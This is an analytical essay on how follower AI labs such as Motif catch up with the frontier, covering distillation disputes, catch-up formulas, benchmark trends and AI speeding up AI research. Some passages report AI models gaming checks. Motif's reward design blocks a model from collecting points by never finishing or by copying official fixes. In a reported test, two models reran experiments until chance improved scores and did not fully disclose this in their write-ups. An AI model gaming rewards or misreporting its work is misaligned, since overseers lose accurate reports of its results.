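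On software repair, Motif 3 ended up about as good as its teachers, scoring 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, between Qwen3.5-122B at 72.0% and MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2%. Its software repair specialist learned only by imitating successful solutions. Its command-line specialist learned by reinforcement learning, and on command-line tasks Motif 3 did much better than the models that Nvidia uses as teachers. It scored more than ten points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the successor to a model that wrote many of Nvidia's command-line examples. The comparison is loose because the developers tested their models under different conditions, but it fits the idea that imitation brings a student close to its teacher and reinforcement learning can take it further.

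Closed American models contributed at least a little to Motif's capability. Motif used GPT and Claude Opus models to find hard questions, and trained its specialist for long documents on ones they often failed to answer. It also used unnamed models to judge answers in several fields, and its report does not clearly identify the model that wrote the software solutions. Closed models could therefore have contributed more, though nothing in the report indicates that they did.

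### The accusations against Chinese labs

The 2026 dispute over distillation concerns closed models whose owners did not agree to it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. According to Epoch AI, it alleged that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each had about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert assumed, MiniMax would have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve post-training.

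In July the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, The Decoder reported. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia processors under US export controls. Neither Epoch AI nor The Decoder reports a reply from any of the accused companies.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which limits how much Fable could have contributed. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and train on a few billion tokens, but too short to pretrain a model of K3's quality. If the accusation is true, Fable's answers improved a model that Moonshot had already largely built.

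Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in a model's writing, since each model overuses certain words and phrases. Comparisons of these habits suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much such comparisons prove, and notes that some people have suggested Anthropic's models trained on text from DeepSeek. A lot of text on the web now comes from language models, so a lab's model can pick up another model's habits without the lab intending it.

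### Can borrowing make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI asks whether labs with little compute can keep up with labs that have ten times more. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI argues that a source of efficiency narrows the gap only if it helps poor labs more than rich ones, and it applies this test to innovation, imitation and distillation.

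Innovation probably favours rich labs. New methods need experiments, which take up most of a typical lab's compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale. Rich labs can also pay more to hire better researchers. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. However, a shortage of compute does push labs to invent more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did with latent attention and GRPO.

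Every developer benefits from imitation, and the most valuable thing a follower learns may be that something is possible. Suppose that a leader has ten ideas, only one of them works, and each costs $10 million to test. The leader spends $55 million on average to find the one that works. A follower that knows which idea worked spends $10 million, and even a vague hint may help it rule out half the ideas.

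After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing little more than AlphaFold 2's general design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, so the missing details mattered. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI heard an unconfirmed story that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks.

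People also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Researchers have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, and Motif's founders brought years of infrastructure work from Moreh. But rich labs also hire from poor ones, and they can read everything that open labs publish. Epoch AI therefore doubts that imitation narrows the gap much. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

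Distillation is the only route that clearly favours labs with fewer resources, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its recipe included other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to become good at long tasks. Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap, but says its evidence is limited.

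Motif 3 supports that conclusion when compared with the frontier. It was still at least six months behind, despite good data, published methods and second-hand distillation. But it scored higher than Inkling, a model from another follower, Thinking Machines, which used eleven times as much pretraining compute. Motif's own innovations contributed only a factor of 1.3, so they explain little of this result. Its focus on agent tasks, which the index rewards, probably explains more.

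The case also shows that Epoch AI underrates what richer companies give away or resell. Nvidia paid for the research behind Nemotron, and the Nemotron data help a lab like Motif much more than a leader that already has its own. Nvidia has good reason to share them because every new lab is a potential buyer of its processors.

Data sellers may provide a similar discount. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article based on conversations in Beijing, repeats anonymous claims about expert-labelled data. A leading lab supposedly pays about $10 million for a dataset and one or two months of exclusive use, after which Chinese labs buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. Nobody has confirmed these figures, but they match Lambert's account of followers buying training environments late and cheaply. The exclusive period would also explain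 part of a lag of a few months, because the follower has to wait for it to end before buying the data and training on it.

### What a new lab must do itself

Even a lab that borrows everything it can has to run its own experiments, because published results don't always carry over, as Arcee found with its tokenizer. Arcee also trained two smaller models, with 6 and 26 billion parameters, partly to check its methods before building the large one. MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy as freely as anyone, still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

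Large training runs also fail in ways that no publication predicts. Training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra became unstable twice, although the engineers had already built smaller versions of the same design. In one case, the prediction error began to rise after about 8 trillion tokens. The engineers had switched part of the calculation to a less precise number format to save time, and small but necessary corrections were lost to rounding. Near 1, this format can only represent steps of about 0.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again. The engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the more precise format.

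The second failure came at around 16 trillion tokens, and the engineers never found its cause. They went back to a copy of the model saved at 15 trillion tokens, started the final phase of training early, in which the adjustments get steadily smaller, and ended the run at 20 trillion. Motif also had trouble with collapsing routers. To catch such problems early, it tracked how many tokens each expert received, how much each expert contributed to the result, and whether any two experts had become too similar. A lab has to find and fix such faults while hundreds of processors are running, and a small lab may not be able to afford a second attempt.

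A new lab also needs environments for reinforcement learning. Motif built its own on free software from Nvidia, but it still had to prepare tasks and checks in 13 areas. Each command-line task ran in an isolated virtual computer for up to 100 turns or an hour. If every training step waited an hour for its slowest task, 100 steps would take more than four days. Motif therefore let the model start new attempts while training continued and threw away any attempt more than one step out of date.

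The checks also have to withstand a model that learns to exploit them. Motif's specialist model for long documents earned a third of a point for declining a question, so Motif gave unfinished answers nothing to prevent the model from collecting those points by never finishing. For software repair, Motif removed solutions that had copied the official fix from the project's history. Office work has no single right answer, so a language model compared each document with a reference. It did this twice, with the order swapped, because such judges tend to favour a particular position. For Korean conversation, Motif gave the highest reward to acceptable answers of 512 to 1,023 tokens, and less to shorter or longer ones.

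## What does fast catch-up say about the speed of AI progress?

With mostly public data and about $15 million of computing, Motif reached a level that the frontier had passed roughly six months earlier. A follower's lag is poor evidence of how fast the frontier is rising, for example in index points a year. The lag depends on how fast the cost of reaching an already achieved level falls, and on how much less compute the follower has than the leader.

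### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

Catch-up efficiency, or g in the formulas below, is the factor by which the training resources needed to reach an already achieved level of capability fall each year. If resources are measured in compute and g = 6, a level that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year takes 10²⁵ FLOP this year.

Ho and colleagues, who described the method behind the ECI, put the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year in December 2025. Ho's earlier work, on data from 2012 to 2023, had given threefold for pretraining alone. The newer estimate uses a simple model:

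capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models across three generations. This let them calculate b for other models and see how fast it rose.

The result is very sensitive to k, the number of points that ten times the compute adds. Suppose better methods add 7.8 points of capability a year. If k is 10, those methods are worth 10^(7.8/10) ≈ 6 times the compute. If k is only 5, they are worth 10^(7.8/5) ≈ 36 times. Ho and colleagues also measured directly how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers considered these results less reliable because they had little data.

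Another analyst applied the direct method to more models, released between 2023 and 2025, and argued that the true figure is much higher. For each five-point step on the AAII, the analyst listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a step fell 57-fold a year on a weighted average across the steps, and 16-fold at the median. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

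A critic pointed out that the results for single steps ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The highest result starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same step about a week later with far less compute, and methods can't have improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute, the average falls from 57 to 44 but the median stays at 16, so the median is the safer number to use. Developers may also have trained newer models for the tests in the index, which would make progress look faster than it was.

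The more basic objection is about inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, so they can reach a given score with less training but cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook Qwen2.5-72B in about seven and a half months with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. But the newer model cost more per answer because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token. The price of a given benchmark performance, which includes the extra tokens, has fallen only 5- to 10-fold a year, and about threefold after correcting for cheaper hardware and competition.

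A company with millions of customers will care whether a model costs $2 or $20 to run, but someone who needs it for one valuable task may not. The move to reasoning models was also a one-time change, so every estimate that spans it includes a jump that followers can't repeat each year.

Newer data allow a rough check of the sixfold rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 145.0 on the ECI. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B came out six and a half months later and has the same score, according to Epoch AI. The "A3B" in its name means that it uses about 3 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Thinking Machines used for Inkling, training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth as much as for the DeepSeek model. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall 22-fold a year. With 20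 trillion tokens, it would fall about 80-fold. Both scores are uncertain by two or three points, and Alibaba may have distilled the model from a larger one. Still, sixfold a year looks too low for followers that can borrow from others.

### Compute at the frontier, technique below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of compute and technique. They used the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

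log-odds of score = β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures the "secret sauce", or whatever lets one company get more from the same compute. In the results, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised scores as much as 7.5 times the compute would. The midpoints of those periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.4 each year.

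Compute mattered most at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the best model in their first period to compute, and 88% in their last. Technique mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a low fixed score (15% after correcting for guesses) fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

Their data cover at most 26 months after the first model reached that score, so the two falls are at least 6-fold and 63-fold a year. These are almost exactly the two figures in dispute, so the same dataset can produce either one, depending on which developers' models are counted. The higher figure comes from very small training runs at a low level of ability, and may not apply to a model like Motif 3.

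Compute was surely important to progress at the frontier, but the paper's estimate that it explains 88% of the improvement is probably too high. The best model in the first period of the data is Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. GPT-4 scores 126 on the ECI, and Llama 2 70B scores 114. The paper puts the growth in compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period, at nearly 5,000-fold. Starting from GPT-4, which was a much larger training run than Llama 2, would shrink that growth and attribute more of the improvement to better methods. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models had only just arrived.

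### A formula for the lag

Suppose that a leader first reaches some level of capability with a training run of F operations. After t years, the same level takes F / gᵗ. A follower that can afford only F / B, where B is the leader's advantage in compute, reaches the level when gᵗ = B, so

t = ln B / ln g

The table gives the lag in months for several values:

| Leader's advantage (B) | g = 6 | g = 20 | g = 60 |
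|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 30 | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| 100 | 31 | 18 | 13 to 14 |

A follower's catch-up time grows with the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute takes only twice as long as one with a tenth.

The formula simplifies by treating g as the same for large and small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If many methods work like this, a small follower gains less from them than the leader does, and its lag will be longer than the formula predicts.

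Motif 3 took almost 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, so B = 100 means a leader's run of about 10²⁶. Its lag on the AAII was six months, or nearly eight without its unusual strength on two tests. Solving the formula for g with a lag of eight months gives

g = B^(1/t) = 100^(12/8) = 1,000

With six months, it would be 10,000. Both figures are far above even the 60-fold estimate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

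### Why Motif 3 needed so little time

The leader's run probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that set new records. Many used "considerably less", and the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The figure for Motif 3 excludes post-training, so a like-for-like comparison would make B even smaller.

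*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) also hints at a lower limit. It reports that Anthropic wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOP and expects this to bring more Claude models under the rules. Some of the models must therefore lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put B between 10 and 100, with 30 as a reasonable middle value.

Anthropic's largest models could be exceptions. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶. He roughly halved his estimate for the Opus 4 series. But Motif 3 scored below Fable, between GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic's mid-sized line. OpenAI has not published the compute used to train GPT-5.3 Codex.

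Motif 3's score may also overstate its ability, because its lag on broader and held-out tests is more like nine to twelve months. If the lag is twelve months, Motif 3 matches GPT-5, for which B is even less certain.

Finally, Motif borrowed things that the leaders had to discover or pay for, such as training data that other companies' models had written. If borrowing saves a factor d in compute, the formula becomes

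t = ln(B / d) / ln g

Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving, so d = 5 is plausible. This correction applies only to low estimates such as that of Ho and colleagues, who left distilled models out of their main calculation. The 60-fold estimate already includes distilled models.

The table makes these changes one at a time:

| Change | B | Lag (months) | d | Required g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
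| Starting assumptions | 100 | 8 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Smaller leader's run | 30 | 8 | 1 | 160 |
| Corrected score | 30 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| Borrowing | 30 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

With all three changes, Motif 3 fits the sixfold estimate. This does not prove the estimate right, because each input is uncertain. For example, with a lag of nine months and no separate allowance for borrowing, the required g is 93. Still, explaining the result does not require a thousandfold yearly gain or a secret breakthrough at Motif.

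Luck and selection could account for some of it too. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as its models at the 10th. If the spread is symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile is about √41 = 6.4 times as efficient as a typical one. Some of this spread is noise in the compute estimates and the single benchmark. But Motif 3 attracted attention because it did well, and Upstage's Solar Open 2, with nearly the same compute, scored ten points lower. Because Motif 3 was the best of four, we should not expect a formula for typical models to fit it.

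### How fast is the frontier moving?

Measuring how fast the frontier is moving requires the leading developers' results. Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, up from 6 before. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that progress had become 90% faster.

Other measures mostly give similar results. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. This "time horizon" used to double every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

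Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures but none in WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task, so frontier progress may have sped up mainly in the skills that labs now train most heavily.

It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. The strongest sign that it did comes from pretraining loss, a model's prediction error on unseen text. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct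 next token rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

The exact factor is uncertain, and METR's range is four to ten. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation for the fast decline: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. This would fit what Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, part of the fast decline came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text.

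Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that loss measures only pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index.

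General capability has not shown a matching jump. By mid-August 2026, six months after the loss began to fall faster, the best ECI score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, two points below Epoch AI's trend line. That gap is within the normal scatter, and the data stop before the autumn's releases. METR has suggested that loss and capability may diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

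Anthropic's models may be an exception. METR fitted a trend of 29 points a year to their recent scores on the company's internal index, which differs from the ECI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Another forum user shows in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the scores well.

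The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later and then caught up, so the industry's frontier did not double its pace twice. This more cautious reading fits the straight ECI line since 2024. A doubling since then is well supported, while a further acceleration in 2026 is plausible but unproven.

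### The same lag can hide a growing gap

When the frontier speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in capability. The next table converts an eight-month lag into points at three paces of progress. The last column uses the formula of Ho and colleagues, with a slope of 4, to show how often the leader would succeed on a hypothetical benchmark where the follower succeeds half the time.

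| Frontier's pace (ECI points a year) | Gap (points) | Leader's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6, as before September 2024 | 4.0 | 67% |
| 14, as since then | 9.3 | 84% |
| 28, if the pace doubled again | 18.7 | 96% |

For some followers, the lag in months has shrunk while the gap in points has grown. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, after 14 months, and was only 3 points below the best model at the time. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind but more than 10 points below the best model.

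The lag formula has no term for the frontier's pace, so fast catch-up can occur at any rate of frontier progress. With B = 30 and g = 20, the lag is about 14 months. If the leaders stopped improving on 1 January 2027, the follower would draw level by the end of February 2028, so catch-up would be rapid even though the frontier had stopped moving. If the frontier instead rose 28 points a year, with the same B and g, the follower would still be 14 months behind, a gap of 32 points.

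In practice the two speeds are linked, because better methods can both advance the frontier and cut the cost of older capabilities. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects AI systems to speed up the search for more. If such methods spread, g rises and followers benefit too, but if the leaders keep them secret, the frontier can advance faster without any change in g.

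Even a precise measurement of g would not show how fast a leader's own methods improve, because part of a follower's 20-fold yearly gain comes from distillation and copying tested ideas, which help a leader much less.

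## Can small developers keep up as the leaders spend more?

The lag formula treats the leader's compute advantage as fixed, but the leading developers spend more every year. If a small lab's budget grows more slowly, its lag in months will grow. Its test scores may still approach the leader's, because many tests have a maximum score that both labs' models eventually come near. On open-ended measures, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the leader's advantage can keep growing.

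### Why cheap and expensive models might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns to compute will bring cheap and expensive models together. They compare a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Their model has three parts:

1. A model's loss, or prediction error, falls as a power law in compute C: loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. No model can remove the last 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the rest.
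2. Any budget goes further each year. Cheaper hardware multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4 and better methods multiply it by 2.8, so the small developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year.
3. The leader gets the same gains and also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

If both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

gap = 1,070 × [(3.92ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

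Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap between them eventually does too. It starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the small developer.

By year twenty the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on one training run, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so its spending growth must slow long before then. Gundlach and colleagues tried versions in which that growth slows or stops after five years, and the gap in loss changed little.

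In this model, the small developer falls further behind in time even as its loss gets closer to the leader's. After ten years, it is where the leader was 4.8 years earlier, and after twenty years the lag is almost ten years. The losses converge only because the leader's later progress hardly changes its loss.

The argument by Gundlach and colleagues assumes that every model is learning to predict the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their result holds when reinforcement learning and machine-written data change what a model learns. This is a serious limitation in 2026, when so much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning. A tiny difference in average loss can also mean a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on knowing arithmetic, so learning it barely lowers the average loss.

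Gundlach and colleagues' data give the argument limited support. By May 2025 the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. But rich labs make cheap models too, so this is weak evidence about small developers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap to the best models seemed constant or growing.

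### Which measures converge and which do not

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues asked whether the result holds for other measures of capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes even though one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. They call it "mighty" if some gap remains. They prove two rules:

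- Any measure with a maximum is meek.
- A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

Almost nothing grows that slowly. Suppose one developer's compute grows as aᵗ and the other's as bᵗ. The logarithms are t × log a and t × log b, so the gap between them widens every year while their ratio stays the same. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, about 0.66 with the growth rates above, so the gap still never closes.

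An example shows how the same model can look weak or strong. Suppose two developers' models both start with a 1% chance of error at each step of a task, and this chance falls in proportion to the reducible part of the loss. The example uses the growth rates from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Years | 100-step task, small developer | 100-step task, leader | Length at 50% success, small developer | Length at 50% success, leader |
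|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 36.6% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 5 | 70.6% | 87.9% | 200 steps | 540 steps |
| 10 | 88.7% | 98.3% | 580 steps | 4,100 steps |
| 20 | 98.6% | 100.0% | 4,800 steps | 250,000 steps |

On the 100-step task, the gap rises to about 17 points and then almost disappears. The same error rates give the leader an advantage in task length that grows to about fiftyfold. A programmer who checks the code every few hours will eventually see little difference between the two models, but anyone who wants to hand over the longest possible project will always prefer the leader's.

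Fogelson and colleagues find such pairs in many fields:

| Capability | Measure that converges | Related measure that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Doing long tasks | Success at a fixed length | Length at 50% success |
| Playing games | Win rate against a fixed opponent | Playing strength, in games where it has no limit |
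| Avoiding misbehaviour | Rate of misbehaviour on a test | Expected harm, if each failure does more damage as models get stronger |

The strongest chess engines may go on improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, which is enough for almost everyone. Some rewards, however, such as certain contracts, go entirely to whoever has the best model, so a leader can win them with a very small advantage.

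The ECI is probably a very useful measure, because capability on that kind of scale rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The gap in points stays the same if the leader always has ten times the follower's compute, and widens if that ratio grows.

The theorems describe the distant future, and the gap can grow before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this using a trend for METR's time horizon, with both developers starting at GPT-4's level. With their numbers, the gap in success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in the autumn of 2026, and the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 points around the end of 2027. They assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is slower than the recent pace, so the dates are only illustrative. For the next few years, what each side spends and shares matters more than their eventual performance.

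### The leaders' growing compute

The leaders can afford to keep scaling up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Higher spending accounts for a threefold increase each year, and better hardware accounts for the rest.

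If a small lab's spending stays flat, the leader's compute advantage therefore triples each year. The lab's lag then grows by 4.4 months a year if the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold annually, and by 7.4 months if it falls sixfold (ln 3 / ln g years, from the lag formula).

So far the best followers have avoided falling further behind by spending more themselves. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese labs has not changed much, and thinks this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It doubts that the gap will narrow in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of processors while export controls hold Chinese labs back. Tang Jie, chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be widening. Beyond those two or three years, the outcome depends on Chinese chip production and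 on how easily labs can rent or smuggle processors.

Leaders also don't spend all their extra money on larger training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute advantage a small developer must overcome to match a particular model may be growing more slowly than the leaders' total spending.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Leaders can also use their own models to speed up their research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed, because the leaders can run more copies of the best models.

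The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On Anthropic's internal index, recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

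METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company said in its stock-market filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the METR report that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

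Google DeepMind's evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, so the two statements may describe much the same work, though the safety report's is more careful.

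Epoch AI tested whether models can invent methods by themselves, giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 processor-hours each to develop a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a paper the models had never seen. Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading and 15% after correcting for slower training. It apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and they disclosed this only in part or not at all in their write-ups.

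This is consistent with METR's estimate, because a model that can't invent a good method can still write code, run experiments and find faults, which is most of the work in a lab. The test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Small labs can rent many of the same assistants, so the leaders' advantage comes from unreleased models and from having more compute to run them. The leaders also keep what they learn secret. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

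If a leader had a lasting advantage, its followers would fall further behind over time. Suppose that a leader and a follower both gain 14 ECI points a year and the follower is six months behind. If only the leader's pace then doubles, the lag grows to nine months after one year and 15 after two. No single leader had pulled away from the others like this by October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. But those companies all have enormous resources, so their close scores are weak evidence of how a lab like Motif will fare.

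### Restricted models and stricter licences

A small developer can learn from a stronger model's answers only if it has access to them. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra faced similar delays. They expect more restrictions, and think that OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop offering outside developers their most capable models. Leading developers have both security and commercial reasons to do so.

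The loss could be large for a lab that relies on distillation. In the calculation that fitted Motif 3 to the lag formula, removing the saving from borrowing increases the lag from 12 months to 23. Motif would lose less than that because it distilled mainly from open models, which it can keep using. But those models may have been distilled from closed ones, so a restriction could still affect Motif later by weakening the supply of open models.

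Open models are also getting less free. Any company that earns more than $20 million a year by selling access to models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. Junghwan Lim told Seo that for Motif 4, Motif is considering selling licences or taking a share of other providers' revenue.

Such terms mostly affect companies that sell access to a model. A rival lab can still learn from a published technical report, so stricter licences may do little to slow catch-up. They may even help small labs catch up, because a lab that earns nothing from its models can't raise its spending. A switch to fully closed models would slow catch-up more. Epoch AI points out that Meta championed open models in 2024 and then moved away from them, and that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases.

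### Nvidia, Korea and the Chinese labs

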